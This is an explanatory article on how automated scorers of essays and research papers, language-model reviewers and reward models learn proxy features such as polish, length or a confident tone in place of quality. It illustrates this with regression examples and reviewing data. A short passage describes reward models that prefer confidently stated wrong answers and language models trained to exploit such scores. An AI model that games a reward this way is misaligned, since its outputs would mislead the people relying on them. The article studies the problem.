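# Proxy features in automated scoring: how models learn correlates of quality, and what that means for fairness

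## What automated scorers measure and what a proxy feature is

An automated scorer is a program that gives a piece of written work, such as a school essay or a scientific paper, a numerical score for quality. In *AI-assisted peer review*, Checco, Bracciale and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on papers from three conferences, using word frequencies, readability formulas and layout measures such as the number of pages. The network could not follow an argument or check a result, but it predicted reviewers' scores on new papers better than a baseline that gave every paper the same typical score.

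Quality is whatever the people using the score want it to measure. For a research paper, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, name two parts of quality: correctness, which they call mostly objective, and significance, which they call entirely subjective. Nobody observes either one directly, so developers use a label, which is a human judgment of the work, such as a review score, an accept or reject decision, or an essay mark. A feature is any property of the work that a program can measure, such as its length or the share of rare words in it.

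Training a scorer means adjusting the numbers inside a model until its outputs match people's judgments of existing work, called labels, as closely as possible. The calculation includes no separate measure of quality. If reviewers overrate polished papers, the model that best fits their labels will overrate polished papers too. The usual accuracy test will not detect this, because it compares the outputs with more labels of the same kind. A proxy feature is a measurable property that correlates with quality, or with the label, but is not itself the quality that the score should measure.

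### Page's trins and proxes

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in 1964, and in 1966 he distinguished "trins" from "proxes." A trin is an intrinsic variable that a reader cares about, such as aptness of word choice. A prox is something a computer can count that approximates a trin or correlates with it. In Page's example, quoted in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), a student with better diction will probably use less common words, so the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones may serve as a prox for diction.

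*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes the method. At least four teachers independently graded 272 high school essays. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program computed thirty proxes for each, and multiple regression found the weighted sum of proxes that best predicted the teachers' grades. Average word length correlated with the grades at 0.51, the number of commas at 0.34, and essay length at 0.32. The measure of common words correlated negatively, at −0.48. Together, the thirty proxes had a multiple correlation of 0.71 with the grades.

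Page defined trins as the intrinsic qualities, but he deliberately used teachers' overall judgments in their place. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, quote him as content "to settle for the correlates of these true characteristics" because nobody understood a reader's judgment well enough to program it. This is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the teacher's grade, but it does not correct the teacher's errors. A prox can also predict a mark while having very little to do with the quality being marked. In a second study, teachers graded 256 essays on five separate traits, and the same thirty proxes predicted the marks for creativity (0.71) slightly better than the marks for mechanics (0.69).

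Four decades later, the treatment of vocabulary had not changed much. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing company, has scored essays since 1999 with a program called e-rater. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes two vocabulary features, an index of how rare the essay's words are in general use and the average word length in characters. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani report that the human scoring guide for the GRE, an ETS test, lists "effective vocabulary" as a criterion. Effective vocabulary often goes with rare, long words, but a writer can have either without the other. Perelman compares rare, long words to a wall of books, which suggests a well-read owner even though anyone can buy books by the foot.

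### Four kinds of scorer

The oldest kind is the weighted-feature essay scorer. One example is e-rater, whose workings ETS has published. Version 2 computes ten features, including error rates for grammar and usage, and converts each into a standardised value z, the distance from the average essay in standard deviations. The score is a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀), where the w's are the weights and a and b convert the result to the marking scale. The weights can come from a regression on human marks, but experts can also set them by hand, and to that extent the scorer is not fitted to labels. Although the weights are readable, the features may not measure what their names suggest. "Organization" compares the essay's parts with those of a standard five-paragraph essay, and "development" is the average length of those parts. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically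 Graded Writing Assessments*, cites a finding by ETS researchers that both features correlate so closely with word count that word count could replace them.

Models trained on review outcomes don't use a predefined list of features. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) took language models with billions of adjustable numbers and trained them further on tens of thousands of anonymised machine learning papers, each labelled only "Accept" or "Reject". Some versions process the extracted text and others images of the pages. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Accept", divided by the sum of its probabilities for "Accept" and "Reject". Because nobody specified which features such a model should use, a developer has to run experiments to find out which ones it does use.

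A language model reviewer is a general-purpose model that is given a paper and a prompt asking for a review, a rating or a verdict. It has not been trained on the venue's decisions. Konan and colleagues tested several such models, asking each for a rating from 1 to 10 and a decision. Half of the test papers had been accepted, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted from 39% to 74% of the test papers, depending on the collection and on whether it received text or page images. Its ratings still ranked accepted papers above rejected ones more often than chance would, so the ordering carries some information, but the point at which a rating becomes an "accept" is close to arbitrary. These reviewers can still rely on proxies without having seen the venue's labels, because they learned from a great deal of other human writing and judgment, which is much harder to inspect than a table of decisions.

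Reward models score the answers that language models give. People compare two answers to the same question, and their choice of the better one is the label. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts the model so that 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) matches the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with a high r. This demands more of the scorer than ranking finished work does, because the language model keeps producing new text as it is trained to score higher. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that two scorers that agree on a fixed set of texts may still reward different revisions of them. The paper's experiments used paper predictors, and it presents the extension to reward models as something to test.

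### Where the labels for papers come from

In machine learning, most new research goes to conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other fields. According to ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide, several reviewers read each anonymous submission, list its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend acceptance or rejection. The authors reply and may revise the paper. The reviewers then discuss it, update their recommendations, and pass them to an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers and may call a meeting about borderline ones. On the review form, reviewers give an overall rating and separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions that year, of which 13,763 reached a decision, based on 76,139 reviews. It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of submissions and 39% of the papers decided.

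A model needs examples of both accepted and rejected papers to learn what separates them, but most venues keep rejected manuscripts and their reviews confidential. Much of this research uses ICLR papers because ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website that makes submissions, reviews, replies and decisions public, even for rejected papers. To study other venues, Checco and colleagues obtained one conference's records from its general chair. Konan and colleagues collected preprints that used a conference's template but never appeared in its proceedings, and treated them as "implied rejects", which are noisier labels than actual decisions.

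In the OpenReview data, the most consistently available anonymous file is the version the authors revised during the discussion, so a long appendix may be there because a reviewer asked for it. In that case, the review helped produce the feature that later "predicts" its outcome.

### Why a feature predicts a label

Some features predict the label because they are part of quality. In its reviewer guide, ICLR asks in a single sentence whether a submission is clear, technically correct and experimentally rigorous. A sample review in the guide gives four reasons for rejecting a paper, the last being that it is "imprecise and unpolished". On this view, a scorer that marks down a confusing paper is measuring part of the paper's quality.

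Other features only correlate with quality. Authors who check their proofs carefully may also check their figures, and authors who ran more experiments have more to put in an appendix. These correlations are real, but they depend on circumstances. Perelman gathered results from several writing tests and found that length accounted for 40–60% of the variation in scores on 25-minute essays, about 20% when students had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. The tests differed in more than time, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But a scorer that learned to reward length from 25-minute essays would be unsuitable for marking coursework.

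A feature can also influence the human judge. A reviewer who sees typing errors on the first page may think worse of the theorem on the fifth. Checco and colleagues call this first-impression bias. It is a form of label bias, a systematic difference between human judgments and the quality they are supposed to report. They offer it as one explanation of their result; the other is that badly presented papers also tend to be worse in substance. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two, since both would produce the same correlation, but the difference matters in practice. An editor has some justification for screening submissions with the scorer if presentation accompanies quality, but if presentation sways reviewers, the scorer is better used to warn authors before review.

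Finally, a feature may mark a group of authors whose labels differ on average. ICLR reports that at its 2026 conference, papers with no author qualified to review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The organisers say that many papers in the first group were clearly of low quality and that many others were excellent. Any formatting or phrasing habit that is more common in that group will therefore predict rejection, and a scorer that learns it will penalise the excellent papers too. A cruder marker appeared in an early version of Checco and colleagues' model, where certain first names counted in a paper's favour. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training set.

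A model trained on labels alone cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires imagining a change to the feature that leaves the rest of the work unchanged.

| Why the feature predicts the label | Does the edit change quality? | Does it change the human label? | Proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is part of quality | Yes | Yes, if the judge notices | No |
| It accompanies quality | No | No | Yes |
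| It sways the judge | No | Yes | Yes |
| It marks a group of authors | No | Only if the judge reacts to the group | Yes |

Whether a feature is a proxy depends on whether it belongs to the quality being scored, not on how easy it is to measure. Spelling is a superficial feature, but command of written English is an explicit criterion on the GRE essay, so there spelling is part of what the test measures. In a biology examination, as Beigman Klebanov and Madnani note, some spelling errors are acceptable if the answer contains the right science, and there the same count of errors becomes a proxy. A feature that seems closely tied to quality can also be a proxy. Konan and colleagues found that the number of times a paper mentions ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see what it contributes, is associated with acceptance. An author can raise that count without running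 any ablations, so it is a proxy for rigour even though it looks like a direct measure.

A feature can also fall under more than one heading. In the simple model that Konan and colleagues fitted to ICLR decisions, longer sentences counted towards rejection. Long sentences can make a paper harder to follow, which is a real fault. They may also be more common in hurried work or among authors who learned to write in another language, or they may irritate a tired reviewer. The model gives sentence length a single weight, −0.18, and the decisions alone don't show how much of it is due to each of these explanations.

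## Why training on human judgments rewards proxies

In an artificial example with known relationships, a little algebra is enough to separate the reasons why a scorer gives weight to a proxy.

The running example is a scorer with two features. Every paper has a quality Q, which nobody observes, and a polish S, which a program can measure exactly. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.5, so better papers tend to be more polished, with many exceptions. The program also has a noisy measure of quality, M = Q + e, where e is a random error with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to anything else. Half the variation in M comes from quality and half from error. M stands for whatever a program can extract from the text that bears directly on the substance, such as whether the experiments include the obvious comparison.

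The scorer's output is aM + bS. Least squares, the method behind Page's regression, chooses the weights a and b that make the average squared difference between the output and the label Y as small as possible. At the best weights, the remaining error has no correlation with either feature, because otherwise a small change in one of the weights would reduce it. That condition gives the two normal equations:

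a·var(M) + b·cov(M, S) = cov(M, Y)

a·cov(M, S) + b·var(S) = cov(S, Y)

Here var is variance and cov is covariance, which equals correlation when both variables have a variance of 1. The variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2. The error e is unrelated to polish, so cov(M, S) is 0.5, the same as for quality.

### Case A: reviewers who judge quality alone

Suppose the reviewers are perfect and the label is quality, Y = Q. Then cov(M, Y) = 1 and cov(S, Y) = 0.5, and the equations become

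2a + 0.5b = 1

0.5a + b = 0.5

The solution is a = 3/7, or 0.43, and b = 2/7, or 0.29. The scorer rewards polish, although no reviewer did. M is unreliable, so a high reading may be a fluke, but this is less likely if the paper is also polished. Least squares therefore gives weight to polish as further evidence of quality.

Using polish makes the scorer more accurate on average, accounting for 57% of the variation in quality instead of the 50% it would account for with M alone. But the scorer does worse on papers that are exceptions to the correlation. For example, an excellent but roughly written paper might have quality 2 and polish −1, while a good, tidy one has quality 1 and polish 1. On average, the scorer gives the excellent paper 6/7 − 2/7 = 4/7 and the good one 3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7, so it wrongly ranks the good paper higher.

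How much weight goes to polish depends on how hard quality is to read:

| Variance of the error in M | Share of M that is quality | Weight on M | Weight on polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) gives a formula for the least-squares weights with any number of noisy features. If the label is a sum of true features with weights β, least squares on noisy readings of those features returns (Σz + Σu)⁻¹Σzβ, where Σz is the covariance matrix of the true features and Σu that of the errors. Without errors, this equals β. When one feature has an error, some of its weight generally moves to the features that correlate with it. The paper also reports tests on real data about crime rates, law students' grades and school pupils'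 grades, with artificial noise added to every feature except race or sex. As the noise grew, the regression's weight on race or sex increased wherever the groups differed on average.

### Case B: reviewers who are slightly swayed

Now suppose polish has a small influence on the reviewers, so that Y = 0.8Q + 0.2S. The covariances with the label are 0.9 for M and 0.6 for S:

2a + 0.5b = 0.9

0.5a + b = 0.6

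This time M gets a weight of 0.34 and polish gets 0.43, more than twice the 0.20 that the reviewers gave it. The reviewers' bias contributes 0.20 of the 0.43. The other 0.23 comes from the difficulty of reading quality, and is 0.8 times the 0.29 from case A. A developer who persuaded every reviewer to ignore polish would remove less than half of the weight on polish.

The weight on polish is therefore poor evidence about the reviewers, and it can be impossible to tell from the data whether they were biased. If the case B labels also contain some random variation (a variance of 0.24 is enough), unbiased reviewers could have produced exactly the same variances and covariances, provided the correlation between quality and polish was 0.58 instead of 0.50 and quality accounted for 37.5% of the variance in M instead of half. Nobody observes Q, so nobody can check which description is right from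 M, S and Y.

Having several reviewers helps only if their biases differ. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which a program could separate real from spurious influences by comparing the people who supplied the labels. Those people must all respond to every real factor, and no spurious factor may influence all of them. If every reviewer likes polish, their labels look the same as if polish were part of quality. Experiments on reviewing would have to test whether polish actually sways reviewers.

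### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The normal equations use the true covariances, as if the training set were infinite. With a finite training set, the estimated weight on polish varies around 0.29, and a larger set only brings it closer to 0.29.

More reviewers per paper would not change this either. They would average out random disagreement in the labels, but Khani and Liang note that random label noise leaves the fitted weights unchanged when there is plenty of data. The weights do depend on the noise in M. If the developer averaged two readings of quality with independent errors, the error variance would fall to 0.5 and the weight on polish would fall from 0.29 to 0.20.

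Large samples can make the weights even harder to interpret. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated a textbook example: ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 simulated days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. When the analysis instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40 (the share of variation that is not error), a correlation of 0.33 remained. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths independently of temperature.

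They then calculated how often this false conclusion would pass an ordinary significance test, which should happen 5% of the time. Larger samples raised the rate, because they make any leftover association easier to detect. With 30,000 observations, weak correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.40, the rate was 76%. Even at a reliability of 0.80, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, it was 25%. So a significant effect of polish in a regression on tens of thousands of reviews does not show that polish matters to reviewers if the regression controls for soundness with only a rough measure.

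### Why accuracy on held-out papers does not reveal the problem

Developers normally test a scorer on held-out papers, set aside at random before training. This test catches overfitting but not reliance on a proxy, because the proxy predicts the held-out labels as well as it predicts the training labels.

In case A, the scorer's outputs correlate with the held-out labels at 0.76. A scorer using M alone would reach 0.71, so a developer who picks the more accurate model will keep polish as a feature. In case B, the scorer's correlation with the labels rises to 0.82, but its correlation with quality is only 0.74. The bias made the labels easier to predict because part of each label is now something the program can measure exactly. It also made the scorer slightly worse at measuring quality.

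The loss grows when the correlation between quality and polish changes. If the two became unrelated in next year's submissions, the case A scorer's correlation with quality would fall to 0.64, while that of the scorer that ignored polish would stay at 0.71. Testing on a random sample of this year's papers cannot reveal this, because quality and polish have the same relationship in every such sample.

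This problem is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a shortcut as a rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In the paper's demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape.

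A model could have solved the original task using shape, location, or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. All three rules give the same answers on pictures from the original source, so a test can distinguish them only if it breaks the link between these features, for instance by changing the sizes at random.

Geirhos and colleagues collected real cases of the same pattern. A program for detecting pneumonia worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training set but much less well on those from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. The language model BERT scored above chance on a test of argument comprehension by relying on words such as "not", and fell to chance when researchers removed such cues. The case closest to scoring papers is a hiring tool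 that Amazon trained on earlier human decisions about job applicants. It favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help because it could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

### Why neural networks lean further towards easy features

The scorer in case A makes the best possible use of its two features, at least if the variables follow normal distributions. Neural networks often rely on easy features more than such a scorer would.

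Early evidence that networks can neglect a useful feature came from a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Each picture had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. One class combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Every network they trained used only the digit. Replacing the photograph made no difference to the output, and neither larger networks nor several standard remedies changed this. The 2026 paper reports that networks can also learn from the photograph if one singles out the highest-ranking components of what they learn, so the neglect is not inevitable.

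Researchers call this preference for simple rules simplicity bias, and it also affects the order in which networks learn. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of how models change during training, collects evidence that networks first learn differences between the averages of the classes, then correlations between inputs, and only later more complicated patterns. Similarly, language models match the overall frequencies of single words very early and learn pairs of adjacent words soon after. *Position* also mentions another possible explanation, that training favours frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in real data. The two explanations predict much the same thing for a paper scorer, since signs of polish are both simple and present on every page.

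In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how reliably a feature indicates the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (availability). Earlier experiments had mixed the two together. They generated artificial data with a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was somewhat less reliable. They then made the shortcut more available by enlarging it in the input, which added no information about the label.

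Since the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut, as the scorer in case A does. The researchers therefore calculated the ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut and subtracted it from the network's. By this measure, the case A scorer would have a bias of zero. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplitude of the core feature, the networks relied on it more than the ideal classifier would, and deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The researchers also argue mathematically, using several approximations, that if two features are equally predictive, a network with one such layer will favour the more available feature and a linear network will not.

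Photographs gave similar results. A standard image network learned to classify land birds and water birds from photographs whose backgrounds matched the type of bird to varying degrees. As the match became closer, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings fell far more than it would have for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers covered parts of the background or removed its colour.

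Predictivity and availability may be hard to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which measures availability differently, finds that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the true label strengthens.

Recent theory explains how an easy feature can crowd out a harder one during training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the spurious feature faster than the harder one early in training if the spurious feature is common and strong enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a small nonlinear network through all of training in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, the label is positive if two inputs differ and negative if they match, so neither input predicts the label alone. A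 third input, the spurious feature, agrees with the label in most examples.

The network's weights on the third input grow first, and exponentially fast. Each training step depends mainly on the examples that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. Once the third input is enough to classify most examples correctly, little pushes the network towards the two-input rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the trained network classifies nearly all ordinary examples correctly but misclassifies nearly all exceptions. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the two-input rule if the third input were absent.

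The outcome is better when exceptions are more common. In simulations, some units eventually learned the two-input rule while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified version with one unit, the rule grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. A paper scorer is probably closer to the case with more exceptions, since many polished papers are rejected. It would then learn something about substance but still rely on polish. It learns the difference from rough strong papers and polished weak ones, so a training set with few of them is poor, however large it is.

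Neural networks also complicate the point about more data. In the running example M is fixed, but a network learns its own measure of quality, and more examples may improve it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. It compares rules by L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the rule's predictions are imperfect. Suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.10, and a better rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.01. The shortcut has the lower total up to 10,000 examples, and the better rule has the lower total after that.

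They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour was an easier clue than its shape, but less reliable. With few examples, networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In another version, small watermarks on the pictures predicted the label better than shape did, but networks had to memorise many patterns to use them. Here networks relied on shape with intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with still more. Across all the versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

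More reviews would therefore shift a paper scorer's weight from polish to substance only if substance better predicts what reviewers write. With enough data, the scorer might also learn subtle marks of particular laboratories, if reviewers' scores vary with them. These experiments used images and artificial data, whereas papers have many overlapping features that each predict a little, a situation that Marty and colleagues say their theory does not yet cover. The direction of the effect is likely to be the same for papers, but its size is unknown.

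### What differs for a language model reviewer

A language model reviewer's weight on polish comes from pretraining and then preference training, not from the normal equations, because nobody fits the model to the venue's labels. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, along with any associations between style and praise that the text contains. In preference training, it is trained against a reward model. Either kind of proxy weight can arise at this stage, because a rater can notice a confident tone at once but may need an hour to check a fact.

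Reward models can penalise hedging whether or not the answer is correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. A language model trained with such a reward model could well favour a paper that overstates its results over one that states its limits plainly, although the experiment used short answers to questions, not papers.

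The direction of a bias is harder to predict. For the same study, the researchers wrote three kinds of answer to school mathematics problems: short correct ones (171 words on average), wrong ones (184 words) and long correct ones (477 words). An older reward model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised length and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. The reward models also scored text higher or lower depending on how closely its style resembled that of particular language models.

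Preference training does not erase what a model learned in pretraining. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to how reward models are usually built. Developers take an existing language model, keep its internal representation of the text, and add a small layer that turns it into a score. If the representation already encodes length or flattery, the new layer can use them in the score.

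Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while models built on Gemma gave them to words about love and relationships. One developer used the same preference data for both, yet its Llama model ranked "Freedom" first and its Gemma model ranked "Love" first. The pretrained models already had the same difference. It also appeared and persisted when the researchers trained new reward models with identical data and settings.

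The result concerns love and freedom, not paper reviews, but it makes it plausible that two language model reviewers with the same prompt will reward different proxies. A developer who replaces the underlying model therefore has to repeat any test for proxies, even if the prompt and papers stay the same.

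## Choosing the target and checking the human labels

In the running example, quality is a number called Q. A developer building a real scorer has to define Q in words before checking whether any label measures it. "A good paper" is too vague, but "a specialist could rely on the main result" and "other researchers will change what they work on" are both usable definitions, and a paper can meet only one of them.

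In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a framework for this from the social sciences. A construct is something people can only infer from what they observe, such as the quality of a paper, and every such inference rests on assumptions that may be wrong. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it captures the intended construct. Validity includes discriminant validity, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) sums up with the question "What else is the measurement capturing?"

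Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height. Errors from an unbiased ruler average out over many measurements, but errors in the heights people report on dating websites do not, because men exaggerate more often than women and by more.

Agreement with human raters is therefore not enough to validate an essay scorer, as Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) argue in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*. They asked two committees of five writing experts how much each aspect of an essay should count. Both committees initially gave 63–71% of the weight to organisation and topical content. In a version of e-rater fitted to human marks, these two aspects received 20–21%. Its developers had fixed the weight on length at 30%, but organisation and content received only about 30% of the remaining weight.

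Using experts' weights did not produce a better scorer, however. One committee chose its weights without seeing the fitted ones, and its scores correlated less well with human marks than scores from the fitted weights did (0.59 against 0.67 on one essay topic, 0.68 against 0.72 on the other). When the same experts re-marked essays on which their scorer and a human rater strongly disagreed, their marks were much closer to the human rater's. They had already complained that e-rater measured organisation too narrowly, and a careful definition of quality does not help much if the features measure it badly.

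### Four possible targets for papers

| Target | What it reports | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the venue took the paper | The choice of committee, the number of places |
| Mean reviewer rating | The average opinion of a few reviewers | Harshness, personal taste, discussion among reviewers |
| Citations | How often later work refers to the paper | The popularity of the field, the authors' fame, time |
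| Fresh expert rating | Experts' answer to a question the developer wrote | Personal taste, biases that the experts share |

Decisions are the easiest labels to obtain and the coarsest, since a narrow rejection counts the same as a hopeless one. Withdrawn papers also have no decision. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public ICLR data in which a quarter of the 2025 papers were withdrawn. Authors tend to withdraw after bad reviews, so a training set of only decided papers lacks many of the weakest.

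Mean ratings keep more information. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed about 6,000 ratings from NeurIPS 2014, another large machine learning conference. About 9% of the variance came from some reviewers being harsher than others. The rest was split almost equally between opinions that a paper's reviewers shared and opinions particular to one reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, but it would also include any bias the reviewers had in common. A developer can correct for harshness only if the data show which reviews came from the same person, and the public ICLR data do not. ICLR has also changed its rating scale several times, so a 6 from 2020 and a 6 from 2022 do not mean the same thing.

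Citations measure something different from review scores. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* that mean review scores and citations per month (on a logarithmic scale) had a correlation of only 0.19 across 15,002 accepted papers. For recent NeurIPS meetings, the correlation was about 0.1 or less. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation for papers accepted in 2014 (0.05) and a weak one for the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

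These figures partly reflect selection, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores. Even so, they show that the choice of measure matters, since a scorer trained on ratings would learn largely different things from one trained on citations. The figures don't establish which measure is closer to quality.

A fresh rating costs the most, but it lets the developer choose the question, hide the authors' names and keep the reviewers from conferring. Cortes and Lawrence recommend separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, because reviewers may weigh these differently when they give a single number. But a narrower question can produce a less reliable answer. In 2014, two independent committees' overall scores for the same papers correlated at 0.55, while their judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated at only 0.27.

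Raters may also fail to judge separate traits independently. In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008), raters marked English learners' essays on six traits. The marks were reliable (0.81 to 0.91 with two ratings per essay). But on one topic, the marks for development and organisation correlated at 0.84, and adjusting for essay length reduced this to 0.39. Overall marks correlated with length at about 0.9. Some of this link with length may be legitimate, since developing an argument takes words, but the correlations cannot show how much.

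A wrong target can do harm even when the features are accurate. In the standard example, American health systems used software to choose patients for extra care, so the construct was how much a patient would benefit. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported that one widely used program predicted medical costs instead, without using race as an input. Sick people cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Better features would only have predicted costs more accurately. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the program would have selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if equal scores had meant equal health.

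### When two committees review the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how far its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021. The chairs picked 10% of papers at random, recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and randomly divided them between two copies of the paper. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the authors did and were told to answer each set of reviews independently.

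| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share if committees chose at random | about 75% | 77% |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The overall rate of disagreement is much lower because both committees rejected most papers. The 2021 rate also counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing reviews, and without them it rises to 26.6%. The 2014 experiment included so few accepted papers that Cortes and Lawrence estimated a second committee would also accept anywhere from 38% to 64% of them.

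Many of the disputed papers were borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the area chairs and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the chair said that the paper could have gone either way, and in 7% that the other committee was right. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. The committees agreed least on the top papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and only three were on both lists. Some authors put more effort into answering the more favourable reviews, which may have skewed the experiment's results.

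Evidence from other conferences is less direct. Huang, an independent researcher, used public scores to simulate second committees for ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that 20–25% of decisions would differ. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because the method gave 21.9% when tested on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the corresponding figure was 26.6%. *Assisting Decision Making in Scholarly Peer Review* (Dycke, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) reports that agreement between individual reviewers at a 2018 language processing conference was 0.36 before the authors replied, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

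Disagreement among reviewers limits how accurately any model can predict their decisions. A bias that reviewers share has more effect on what a scorer learns, and agreement between committees does not rule out such a bias.

### Why agreement can hide a bias

Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would agree perfectly and be wrong. The running example shows the same thing with realistic amounts of noise. Suppose each committee's average rating includes an independent random error, and compare three kinds of committee:

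| What the committee rates | Variance of the error | Correlation between two such committees | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone (Q) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Mostly quality (0.8Q + 0.2S) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Polish alone (S) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The correlation between committees at NeurIPS in 2021 was 0.59, which roughly fits any of these rows. But if the committees' errors are independent, a label's correlation with quality cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between committees, which is 0.77 here. It reaches that limit only if quality is the only thing the committees' scores have in common.

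### Whether style and identity sway reviewers

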